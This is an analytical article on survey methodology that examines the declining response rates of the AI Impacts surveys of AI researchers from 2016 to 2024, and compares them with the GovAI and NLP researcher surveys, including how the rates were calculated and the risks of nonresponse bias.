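# Falling response rates in the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

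## What the surveys are and how a response rate is calculated

AI Impacts is a research project, led by Katja Grace, that studies how artificial intelligence may develop and affect society. It runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities, how fast AI will progress, and how good or bad the consequences are likely to be. The survey has had four waves, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts collected the answers for the latest wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

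In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, Grace notes that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. The surveys' most quoted results are researchers' estimates of the chance that AI ends very badly for humanity. These estimates come only from the researchers who responded, and the share who respond has roughly halved since the series began.

AI Impacts picks its respondents by publication record. For each of the last three waves, it went through the previous year's papers at a fixed set of venues, looked for the authors' email addresses, and wrote to them individually. The venues are mainly conferences because most machine-learning research is published there. The 2016 and 2022 waves covered the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) and ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added a third, ICLR, along with the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI and one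 journal, JMLR.

| Wave | Venues | Respondents in the results | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | the same six | 1,580 | 10% |

The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2016 rate comes from the paper on that wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the rates for 2022 and 2023. The 2024 rate comes from a Hungarian press account of the results, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

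The response rate falls from each survey to the next. The size of the fall is less certain than the four rounded rates suggest, because the surveyor has to decide what to count in the numerator and denominator.

### What goes into the fraction

A response rate is the number of responses divided by the number of people invited. In 2023 AI Impacts collected about 21,800 authors' names and found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of them, which became the invitation list. Invitations to 1,607 of these addresses bounced, leaving 18,459 working ones. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything and 2,778 answered at least one question, of whom 2,650 finished.

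AI Impacts counts anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent. Qualtrics, the survey software, labels some responses "finished", which according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) appears to mean that the person saw the last question. Someone who finished may therefore have skipped questions. Survey researchers usually separate complete responses from partial ones, but the ESPAI count of 2,778 includes both.

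The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body in the field, publishes standard definitions that allow several ways to calculate a response rate. The surveyor chooses whether to count partial responses, how much of the questionnaire a person must answer for a response to count as partial, and how to treat people whose eligibility is unknown. For example, someone who doesn't reply after four reminders may be a busy NeurIPS author, or a namesake who has never written a paper on AI. The surveyor can include all such people in the denominator, which gives the lowest rate, or exclude them all, which gives the highest. The surveyor can also estimate what share of them belong to the target group and include only that share.

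A namesake on the invitation list is a wrongly invited recipient, meaning someone who is not in the group under study. Portfolio reports 2,052 responses to the 2024 survey, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts filtered out the people it had invited by mistake. There must also be wrongly invited people among those who never replied, but they are much harder to identify.

For 2023 the raw counts are good enough to work out the rate under several definitions side by side:

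| Who counts as a response | Over 18,459 working addresses | Over all 20,066 addresses | Over about 21,800 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the survey (3,270) | 17.7% | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| Answered at least one question (2,778) | 15.0% | 13.8% | 12.7% |
| Reached the end (2,650) | 14.4% | 13.2% | 12.2% |

The published 15% is the middle row of the working-address column. Hardly any surveyors would count people who only opened the questionnaire, so the realistic range is about 12% to 15%. Leaving out bounced addresses makes sense for measuring willingness to answer, because nobody can decline an invitation that never arrived. But the researchers at those addresses also published at one of the six venues, so they belong to the population that the survey describes. For estimating the share of that population that responded, 13.8% is the better number, and 12.7% is arguably better still.

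Researchers who published nothing at the chosen venues in the relevant year are not on the list and don't count in the response rate, so a rate of 100% would still leave them out. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the 2024 sample probably underweights people at the frontier AI companies because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

The trend in response rates depends on whether partial responses count, because completion rates differed between waves. Grace and colleagues report that 2,650 of 2,778 respondents (95%) finished the survey in 2023, compared with 536 of 738 (73%) in 2022. Counting only finishers lowers the 2022 response rate from 17% to roughly 12%, and the 2023 rate only slightly, to 14.4%. By that measure, participation rose between the two waves.

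The drop from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 also shrinks when both rates are calculated the same way. In 2024, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10.3%. The same calculation gives 13.8% for 2023, so the fall is about three and a half points instead of nearly five. If 8% of the 2024 addresses bounced, as in 2023, the 2024 rate over working addresses would be about 11%. The decline from 2023 to 2024 appears in every one of these recalculations, but the decline from 2022 to 2023 does not appear in all of them.

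### Nonresponse and the error it can cause

Unit nonresponse means that an invited person does not take the survey at all, as happened with 15,681 of the working addresses in 2023. Item nonresponse means that a respondent skips a question or leaves before reaching it. Item nonresponse was small in 2023. Excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The lowest figure, about 90%, was for a question on how many years it would take to automate the job of AI researcher.

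The 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing count as unit nonresponse, but they had seen some of the questions and could have left because of them. Grace argues in the FAQ that they had little opportunity to do so, because the survey shows at most three pages before requiring an answer, and only the third mentions human extinction.

Missing answers do harm when the people who gave none would have answered differently. Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ, on the matter in question, from those who do not. For an average there is an exact expression for it. Write *r* for the response rate, *R* for the respondents' mean and *N* for the mean that the nonrespondents would have given. The mean for everybody, *M*, is a weighted average of the two:

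*M* = *r* × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *N*

The survey reports *R*. Subtracting *M* from it gives the bias:

*R* − *M* = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)

In words, the bias is the share who did not respond, multiplied by the gap between respondents and nonrespondents.

Suppose a surveyor asks 1,000 authors for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that AI leads to disaster. Two hundred answer, with a mean of 12%, and the other 800 would have given a mean of 10%. The mean for all 1,000 is 10.4%, so the survey's estimate is 1.6 points too high (0.8 × 2). If only 100 answer and the gap between the respondents' and nonrespondents' means is still 2 points, the bias is 1.8 points (0.9 × 2), so halving the response rate adds 0.2 points. If those 100 have the same mean as the other 900, the bias is zero, even with a response rate of 10%. With a response rate of 20% and a gap of 10 points, the bias would be 8 points.

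A lower response rate widens the range of possible error. If 200 of 1,000 authors answer and their answers average 12%, the other 800 could in principle all have said 0% or all have said 100%, so the true mean lies between 2.4% and 82.4%. If only 100 answer, with the same average, the range is 1.2% to 91.2%. These ranges are too wide to be useful and their extremes are very unlikely, so arguments about nonresponse bias are nearly always about the gap between the views of respondents and nonrespondents. That gap can also change as the response rate falls. If the people who stop answering are mostly indifferent, the remaining respondents have stronger views than before, and the bias grows because both the share of nonrespondents and the gap increase.

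ESPAI often reports medians, and the formula does not apply to them. If more than half of the invited people do not respond, their answers could put the median anywhere, so in this worst-case sense a 21% response rate guarantees no more about the median than a 10% rate does. Item nonresponse is easier to bound because it is small. Grace argues in the FAQ that even if the 5% of 2023 respondents who left early had been exactly the least worried 5%, the true median would be only slightly lower, at about the 47th percentile of the answers collected.

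With unit nonresponse, nobody observes how the nonrespondents would have answered. Surveyors can look up other facts about them and check whether those facts go with different opinions. Grace and colleagues did this in 2023, using public data on samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Women, for example, were 66% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, but only around one in ten researchers in either group was a woman, so the shares differed by about 3.4 percentage points. Even if women's average estimate of some risk differed from men's by 10 points, respondents and nonrespondents would differ by only about a third of a point as a result. The same calculation works for any trait that someone can look up. It doesn't work for the trait that matters most here, how worried a researcher is about AI, because publication pages don't list it.

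### The two questions about catastrophe

Two ESPAI questions bear on the worst outcomes, and they differ in ways that affect any comparison between waves.

The extremely-bad-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. ESPAI defines HLMI as the stage at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The question asks how positive or negative HLMI's overall effect on humanity would be in the long run, and respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, which run from "extremely good" through a roughly neutral middle to "extremely bad". The wording offers one example for each end of the scale: a rapid increase in human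 flourishing for the best outcome and human extinction for the worst.

The extinction question makes no assumption about HLMI and has no list of outcomes to share the probability among. It comes in three wordings, and chance decides which one a respondent sees:

- The general wording asks for the probability that future advances in AI cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
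- The control wording asks about the same outcome, but only where the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year wording repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

Taken literally, the general wording covers everything in the other two, so a consistent person should never give it the lowest number of the three. Each respondent sees only one wording, so the survey can't check this for individuals. In 2023, about half of those who answered saw the general wording, and about a quarter saw each of the others.

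Both questions cover more than extinction. The extinction question also includes permanent disempowerment, and "extremely bad" covers whatever the respondent thinks qualifies, with extinction as the example. Grace lists this as a limitation in the FAQ because it is unclear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction and some mentioned other disasters in comments.

The extremely-bad-outcome question also comes early and respondents cannot skip it, while the extinction question comes at the end. This made little difference in 2023, when 97% of respondents answered the early question and 95% answered some version of the late one. It would matter more in a survey like the 2022 one, which over a quarter of respondents did not finish.

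Only the question about extremely bad outcomes goes back to 2016. The general and control wordings of the extinction question first appeared in 2022, when 149 and 162 people answered them, respectively. The 100-year wording first appeared in 2023.

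## The surveys of 2016 to 2022: AI Impacts, GovAI and the NLP community

Response rates in the AI Impacts surveys fell from 21% in the first wave, which Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Dafoe and Zhang then worked on a similar survey in 2019 with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group then at the University of Oxford. Two more surveys followed in early summer 2022, the second wave of the AI Impacts survey and a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

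The organisers of three of these four surveys e-mailed authors from the same two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so their response rates are partly comparable. The NLP team put out an open call instead, so its 5% can't be compared with the other rates in the same way.

### The 2016 wave

The 2016 team set out to survey every researcher who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences. They contacted 1,634 authors and received 352 responses between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The response rate was 21.5%, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports as 21%.

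The team worried that researchers with strong views would be more eager to answer, so they kept the questionnaire short and confidential and left its content and goals out of the invitation e-mail. The opening page, which AI Impacts later published in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, describes a study of progress in AI and gives an estimated completion time of 12 minutes. Grace and Salvatier give their affiliation only on the closing page, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Respondents who relied on the questionnaire alone would have learned of that connection only after answering everything, though anyone who recognised the sender of the e-mail could have guessed earlier.

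According to the closing page, the team sent $250 to every tenth person, an average of $25 each, so 352 respondents would have cost about $8,800. Respondents in this first wave could also sign up there for an invitation to another survey, on automation and jobs, by a group at Oxford.

Neither the paper nor the printout mentions reminders, so the published record doesn't show whether the 21% response rate followed one e-mail or five. The omission matters because reminders made a large difference in 2022.

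The team did check who had failed to answer. They took a random sample of 399 nonrespondents and looked up both groups on academic websites, LinkedIn and Google Scholar:

| | Respondents | Nonrespondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years since starting a PhD | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| First degree in Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| First degree in North America | 25.4% | 22.1% |

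The 2016 respondents were on the whole more junior than the nonrespondents. Nonrespondents had 65% more citations on average and two and a half more years in the field, and women were about half as common among respondents as among nonrespondents. Chance alone would rarely produce gaps of this size in samples of 400. The paper describes the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin as small, but the first three seem larger than that.

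This matters only to the extent that junior and senior researchers hold different opinions, and they apparently did not differ on the timing of HLMI. In a regression, the team found no detectable link between a researcher's forecast and their citations, seniority or gender. Forecasts did differ greatly by the region of a researcher's first degree. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. But respondents and nonrespondents differed least on region, by three or four percentage points. Multiplying that by the 44-year gap suggests an error of a year or two in the overall forecast, which is much smaller than the disagreement among respondents. The regression covered only HLMI dates, so it doesn't show whether senior researchers would have given different answers to the question on extremely bad outcomes.

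The comparison includes 406 respondents, 54 more than the 352 in the headline figure, and the paper does not explain the difference. The extra 54 may be people who started the questionnaire but did not finish it. If so, the comparable response rate for 2016 would be 406 of 1,634, or 25%, because later waves count partial responses. The rate would then have fallen by nearly 8 points between 2016 and 2022 instead of about 4. The extra 54 could equally be duplicates or late entries. I would not put much weight on any one explanation, but the 2016 response rate is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

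### GovAI's survey of 2019

The GovAI team copied much of the 2016 design. They e-mailed researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and offered the same reward, a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card. Respondents answered between 16 September and 13 October 2019, half the time the 2016 team had allowed, and the questionnaire took a median of 17.4 minutes. Because of a technical error, some people received a version with questions missing, so the team sent out a corrected survey that respondents completed in March 2020.

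The team published the results in two papers with different response rates. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) gives a rate of 17%, based on 524 of the 3,030 people contacted completing at least part of the survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) divides the same 524 by 2,652 and gives 20%.

The denominators differ because the GovAI team wrote to two groups. The 2,652 are the authors from the 2018 conferences. The 3,030 also include the people who had answered the 2016 wave, whom the team contacted again. (The 352 people from 2016 and the 2,652 new ones make 3,004, and the papers leave the other 26 unexplained.) The denominators are therefore easy to reconcile, but the numerator is not, because the 524 can't be both the responses from the new authors alone and the responses from everybody. Of the people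 from 2016, 84 answered again. There are two ways to fit them in:

- If the 524 include these 84, then 440 of the 2,652 new authors responded, which is 16.6%, and the overall rate is 17.3%.
- If the 524 leave them out, the new authors responded at 19.8%, and the overall rate is 608 of 3,030, or 20.1%.

So the response rate among new authors, the figure comparable to the ESPAI waves, is between 16.6% and 19.8%. In the forecasting paper, Zhang and colleagues write that their survey had a higher response rate than the other surveys of AI researchers they had reviewed. That comparison can't include the 2016 wave, whose rate was higher on either reading.

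Many of the 524 answered only part of the questionnaire. To get a clean set of HLMI forecasts, the team dropped 214 people who had not answered the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities fell for later years, and 2 who had typed uninterpretable text. That left 296 people, or 11% of the authors from the 2018 conferences, with usable forecasts on the question that the paper is about. The questions missing from the faulty version may account for some of the 214.

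As in 2016, the people who answered GovAI's survey were less prominent than those who did not. Respondents had lower h-indexes (someone has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each) and were more likely to work at universities than in industry. Men made up 91% of respondents and 89% of nonrespondents, so gender made little difference this time. The team saw no worrying response bias, but like the 2016 team, they could check only information in public profiles.

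### The people GovAI asked twice

GovAI re-contacted all 352 respondents from the 2016 wave, and 84 of them (24%) answered. This was a rare case in which a survey team knew that the AI researchers it contacted had all answered an earlier survey.

Of the 352 people who took the 2016 survey, 24% took the next one. If willingness to answer were a fixed trait, so that some people always reply and others never do, nearly all of them should have replied again. If it depended mostly on circumstance, such as a deadline or a full inbox that week, they should have replied at about the same rate as anybody else. The 24% rate is much closer to the second case.

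The rate among newcomers was either 19.8% or 16.6%, depending on the unresolved numerator, so the 24% is about 4 or 7 points higher. A 4-point gap could easily be chance, because the 24% comes from a group of only 352 people. A 7-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Either way, having answered once made people at most slightly more likely to answer again.

Survey fatigue could explain this, since the 2016 respondents had already taken the survey and may not have wanted to repeat it, but other explanations also fit the data. Past respondents might be unusually willing people whom the first survey had tired out, with the two effects roughly cancelling. Many may also never have seen the message. The 2016 respondents were fairly junior, and more than three years had passed, so a good number had probably changed jobs and email addresses by 2019. The published account does not separately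 count bounced addresses for this group. A fair test of fatigue would need a comparison group that was equally willing but had never been surveyed, and no such group exists here.

The re-contact shows that few people answered both waves. Of the 1,634 authors on the original list, 84 (about 5%) responded both times. After exclusions, the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. When a later survey gives a different result, the respondents may have changed their minds or different people may have responded, and comparing the totals does not separate these explanations.

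A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals change their forecasts. GovAI's fresh sample of authors put the date for a 50% chance of HLMI at 2060, close to the 2058 that the team calculated for the 2016 wave, but the 49 people in the panel moved their forecast back 14 years, from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the shift is not statistically significant and is weak evidence of a real change. The two groups' forecasts are also not strictly comparable, because the panel answered with the 2016 definition of HLMI while the newcomers saw a looser one (machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them).

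Who dropped out of the panel may also matter. Among the 2016 respondents who did not answer the second survey, 29% had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 14% of those who did. Since respondents from Asia gave much earlier dates for HLMI in 2016, a panel that loses them will tend to give later dates even if no one changes their forecast. In a regression on several traits together, none had a statistically significant link with answering again, but with only 84 responses the regression could have missed real links.

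### The open call to NLP researchers

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that a group centred on New York University ran from May to June 2022. Respondents agreed or disagreed with statements about controversial issues in NLP, such as whether language models understand language and whether AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. They also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, which is why the team called it a metasurvey.

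The target group was anyone who had written at least two papers in three years for the venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional society in the field. From the society's publication archive, the team counted 6,323 such people. They did not draw up a list of e-mail addresses for all of them. Instead they advertised:

- They sent a call for participation to the ACL's membership mailing list.
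- Four team members handed out flyers, and stickers reading "I took the NLP survey", at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin.
- They posted on Twitter, where other users shared the original message more than 100 times, on WeChat to reach researchers in China, and in several Slack channels, one of which had more than 470 members.
- They wrote personally to 568 senior authors, each with at least eight qualifying papers since 2019.

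For each respondent, the team gave $10 to a charity the respondent picked from a short list. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 said they met the two-paper criterion. The team discarded the other 153 responses and divided 327 by 6,323, which gives about 5%.

This is less than a quarter of the 2016 ESPAI rate, but the two numbers don't measure the same thing. In a survey with an invitation list, the organisers know whom they wrote to. Apart from a message that lands in a spam folder, anyone on the list who does not reply has turned them down. With an open call, nobody knows how many people in the target group ever heard about the survey, and someone who missed the tweet and skipped the conference in Dublin has not refused anything. The 5% is the product of two unknown shares:

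share of the target group that responded = share that heard of the survey × share of those who then responded

If all 6,323 researchers had heard of the survey, the response rate would be 5%. If 3,000 had, it would be 11%, and if 1,500 had, it would be 22%, slightly above ESPAI's best year. The data give no reason to prefer any of these figures. The 5% is best described as an estimate of coverage, the share of the field that responded, rather than a measure of how willing NLP researchers were to take part. Only the 568 senior authors, whom the team invited by name, provide a proper denominator for a response rate.

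A low coverage figure and a low response rate point to different problems. In the ESPAI waves, the organisers choose whom to invite, and the risk lies in who declines. In an open call, the sample also depends on who sees the call, and Michael and colleagues found signs of this in their own survey. People in the United States made up 58% of their respondents but only 35% of the ACL's members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. China, India and Japan were all well short of their share. The team suspected that the imbalance came largely from Twitter and their own personal networks, and about three quarters of the respondents did use Twitter for their work.

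The survey may also have leaned towards established researchers, the reverse of the pattern in the ESPAI and GovAI surveys, where nonrespondents were the more prominent group. Students made up 35% of respondents, compared with 53% of ACL members, and the personal letters to senior authors may have contributed to the difference. But the ACL's student members include many people who have not yet published two papers, so the comparison can't show whether established researchers were overrepresented, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge.

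The NLP team's e-mail to ACL members also described the survey and its purpose, whereas the 2016 ESPAI team had hidden theirs. This gave researchers who enjoy arguing about the direction of their field a reason to take part, and those who find such arguments tiresome a reason not to. The 5% is a different quantity from the 21% and 17% and should not go on the same chart. It does not show that ESPAI does well, or that researchers have stopped answering surveys.

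### The 2022 wave

AI Impacts opened its second wave on 12 June 2022, while the NLP survey was running or had just closed, and took responses until 3 August. It invited researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), about 4,271 people were invited and 738 responded, some only in part, for a response rate of 17%.

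AI Impacts randomly divided everyone who had published at the two conferences between its own 2022 survey and one that other researchers were running, which it does not name. It then e-mailed the people in its share whose addresses it could find. Grace and colleagues confirm the split in their paper on the 2023 wave, describing the 2022 list as a randomly selected half of the authors.

Because the split was random, each half had, on average, the same mix of senior and junior, worried and unworried people, so 17% should be a fair estimate of the whole group's response rate. The split also stopped the two surveys from competing for the same people, which would probably have lowered both rates. Half of the 2021 authors came to more than two and a half times the entire 2016 list, which shows how fast the field had grown. The full list would have had about 8,500 people. The split also shows that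 by 2022 AI Impacts was not the only group that wanted these researchers' opinions.

AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 wave or the GovAI survey, to build a panel of its own, and gave them a slightly longer questionnaire that repeated the questions they had answered earlier. For the 2016 respondents, this was the third request in six years. A separate response rate for this panel could have added another round to the evidence from GovAI's re-contact, but the published results do not include one.

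It is unclear whether AI Impacts paid respondents in 2022. Its account of that survey doesn't mention payment. In AI Impacts' FAQ on the method, Grace lists payments among the ways she has tried to raise the response rate over the years, but she is writing mainly about 2023. The 2022 invitation included a link to the 2016 survey's Google Scholar page. That page doesn't mention extinction risk, so Grace thinks recipients would have learned little from the link, although a curious recipient could have clicked through to the paper.

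### Logos, affiliations and reminders

Grace also describes trials from 2022 that tested the common suspicion that worried researchers might be quicker to reply to an ESPAI invitation, and sceptics might delete it, if it names an organisation associated with AI risk. She sent the survey under different combinations of names and logos, including the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford centre that studied threats to human survival), MIRI, AI Impacts, and no organisation at all.

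All the combinations of logos got response rates of 8% to 9%. Response rates varied more by stated affiliation, but in no sensible pattern. They were especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute, which Grace attributed to noise. She thinks she would have noticed if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had notably encouraged people to take part.

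As Grace says herself, this was not a careful scientific experiment. She was trying to raise the response rate, and what she did to raise it got in the way of measuring the effect of a logo:

- She changed other parts of the invitation at the same time, so a difference between two versions could come from the wording as easily as from the logo.
- She sent the versions one after another. A batch that went out just before a conference deadline might have done worse whatever was printed on it.
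- She gave more invitations to the versions that seemed to be doing well. A version that did badly at first through bad luck got little chance to recover.
- The batches were tiny.

The small size of the batches is the most serious of these. Grace doesn't give the numbers, but suppose that a version went to 100 people and that its true response rate was 8.5%. Chance alone could put the observed rate anywhere between about 3% and 14%. Telling a true rate of 8% from a true rate of 10% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 3,200 people per version, so a test of two versions would have needed 1.5 times as many people as were on the 2022 list. The trials could have detected a logo that doubled the response rate, but not one that raised it by a fifth.

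Even with larger batches, equal response rates would not show that the same kinds of people responded to each version. A MIRI logo might attract some worried researchers and put off an equal number of sceptical ones, which would leave the rate at 8% or 9% and still bias the answers. Grace would have had to compare the answers from each version to rule that out, and her account covers only response rates. The trials are therefore decent evidence that no logo had a huge effect on the number of people who took part, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the logos changed the mix of respondents.

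The response rate was 8% to 9% before AI Impacts had sent most of its reminders, and it reached about 17% after several. Roughly half of the 738 respondents had therefore left at least one message unanswered. Some of them would presumably have responded without another reminder, so the reminders can't explain the whole increase. Even so, the reminders had a far larger effect in 2022 than any logo that Grace tried.

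This makes every comparison of response rates between surveys less reliable than it looks. If stopping after one e-mail would have given 2022 a rate of around 9%, the difference between one reminder and four could be larger than the gap between the 21% of 2016 and the 17% of 2022. There is no record of how many reminders went out in 2016 and 2019.

### Comparing the four

Among the surveys with an invitation list, chance is unlikely to explain the drop in response rate between 2016 and 2022. With lists of this size, chance moves the 2016 rate by about 2 percentage points in either direction and the 2022 rate by about 1, but the two rates differ by more than 4. This comparison doesn't show whether the drop reflects the researchers' patience, the makeup of the conferences or how AI Impacts ran the surveys.

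The timing of the drop is harder to establish because it depends on whether the 524 include GovAI's 84 repeat respondents. If they don't, the response rate among new authors fell gradually, from 21.5% in 2016 to 19.8% in 2019 and 17.3% in 2022. If they do, the rate was already 16.6% in 2019, and the whole fall took place in the first three years, when far fewer people were worrying publicly about AI than in 2022. Even then, the drop might be due to how GovAI ran its survey, which was longer than the 2016 one and open for half as long.

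The table puts the three surveys with invitation lists side by side and the open call in the last column.

| | ESPAI 2016 | GovAI 2019 | ESPAI 2022 | NLP metasurvey 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target group | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2015 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2018, plus the 2016 respondents | Random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML 2021 | Authors of at least two ACL papers in three years |
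| Recruitment | Individual e-mails | Individual e-mails | Individual e-mails | Open call, plus 568 personal e-mails |
| Dates | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | 16 September to 13 October 2019, with corrections in March 2020 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | May to June 2022 |
| Incentive | $250 for one in ten | $250 gift card for one in ten | Not recorded | $10 to charity per respondent |
| Reminders | Not recorded | Not recorded | Several | Repeated advertising |
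| Responses | 352 | 524 | 738 | 327 in the target group, 480 in all |
| Denominator | 1,634 people invited | 2,652 or 3,030 people invited | About 4,271 people invited | 6,323 people who qualified |
| Percentage | 21% | 20% or 17% | 17% | 5% |
| What it measures | Response rate | Response rate | Response rate | Coverage of the target group |

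## The 2023 survey: six venues, payment for everyone, and a 15% response rate

For the third wave, in October 2023, AI Impacts invited nearly five times as many people as in 2022, offered each of them $50, and e-mailed most of them six times in two weeks. The response rate was 15%, two percentage points lower than in 2022.

### From author lists to invitations

Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published a paper at the six venues in 2022. They looked for addresses in those papers, in other AI papers and elsewhere, and found them for 92% of the names, or 20,066 people. They wrote to everyone they could reach, instead of a random half as in the previous wave.

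The longer list of venues still left out FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on the ethics of AI. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the omission in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, published in early 2024.

The four added venues probably also lowered the response rate. Grace and colleagues don't break down the invitation list by venue, but they do for the 3,270 people who opened the survey: 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 only at the new venues. A full list for NeurIPS and ICML would have had about 8,500 people in 2022. If that number stayed the same in 2023, about 22% of the NeurIPS and ICML group opened the survey, compared with 12% of the others. The conferences are growing, so the real gap is probably smaller, but the NeurIPS and ICML list would have had to grow by more than a third in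 one year for the gap to vanish. This rough calculation suggests that some of the two-point fall since 2022 came from asking different people.

AI Impacts put the 20,066 addresses in random order with a spreadsheet function, then assigned the first 1,003 to a pilot group that would be paid and the next 1,003 to a pilot group that would not. The other 18,060 formed the main group.

| | Pilot groups (2,006 addresses) | Main group (18,060 addresses) |
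|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 5 October | 10 October |
| Invitation | 11 October | 15 October |
| Reminders | 13, 18, 20, 22 and 23 October | 17, 20, 22 and 23 October |
| Survey closed | 24 October | 24 October |

The announcement invited questions, and the team discussed concerns with the researchers who wrote back. The e-mails gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people's opinions about risk would not affect whether they took part. But they also named AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn, and linked to the earlier surveys, whose questions were nearly identical. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients could follow the links to find out what the survey would ask, and add that recipients were increasingly likely to know the survey already.

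### The payment pilot

The pilot randomly assigned people to two groups. The invitation to one group offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the invitation to the other offered nothing, so a clear gap between their response rates would have to come from the money. After four days and one reminder, the paid group had a higher response rate, and the team decided to pay everyone, including the people in the unpaid group.

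Grace and colleagues write that the paid group had "substantially higher response rates", but neither their paper nor AI Impacts' web page on the survey gives the rate for either group. If 8% of addresses bounced, as in the whole survey, each group had about 920 working ones. With a true response rate of 15%, the observed rate in a group that size would usually fall between roughly 13% and 17%. The two groups would have to differ by about 3 points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance. The pilot was therefore large enough to detect a moderate effect of payment, whereas the 2022 batches were too small to detect a moderate effect of logos.

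Only the first four days give a clean comparison, because after that both groups had the same offer. Four days may also be too short, because some people who answered quickly for $50 might have answered for nothing after the third reminder. If so, the early gap exaggerates how much payment raised the final response rate.

The response rate for an entirely unpaid survey would be 15% divided by the factor by which payment raised the rate:

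| If payment multiplied the rate by | Rate without payment | Responses without payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 12% | about 2,200 |
| 1.5 | 10% | about 1,850 |
| 2 | 7.5% | about 1,400 |

If "substantially higher" means at least a gap too large to be due to chance, the response rate without payment would probably have been 12% or lower. A reasonable guess is 10% to 12%, but it depends on how the word "substantially" is read. The two groups' response rates after four days would allow a proper estimate.

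The comparison also depends on what AI Impacts paid in 2022, and the only evidence for that is a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Under AI Impacts' post announcing the 2023 results, a critic called lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100 each. Someone who is evidently Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". The critic found this hard to believe and asked whether the result was statistically significant, but nobody in the thread answered.

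The $100 result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 pilot. Grace may have tested the $100 offer as she tested the logos, in small batches sent one after another, which would make the result mostly noise. That seems more likely than $100 from a stranger looking like a scam when $50 doesn't. The 2023 pilot randomly assigned people to groups of about a thousand, so it deserves much more weight.

At $50 each, paying all 2,778 respondents would have cost about $139,000, compared with about $8,800 in 2016. The actual cost may differ because some respondents could not receive a reward. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment was equivalent to nearly $190 an hour. In some countries, the payment service allowed only a donation to charity, so the offer was not equally attractive to everyone.

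### Payment, reminders and time in 2016, 2022 and 2023

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066 |
| Payment | $250 for one in ten | $100 tried, extent not recorded | $50 for everyone |
| Announcement before the invitation | Not recorded | Not recorded | Yes |
| Reminders | Not recorded | Several | Four (five for the pilot groups) |
| Days open | 56 | 52 | 9 (13 for the pilot groups) |
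| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

The 2023 survey was open to most people for nine days, compared with seven or eight weeks in the earlier waves. Someone on a two-week trip in mid-October could have missed it. The team partly made up for this by sending reminders every two or three days, but most people could no longer reply several weeks after being invited, as they could in 2016 and 2022.

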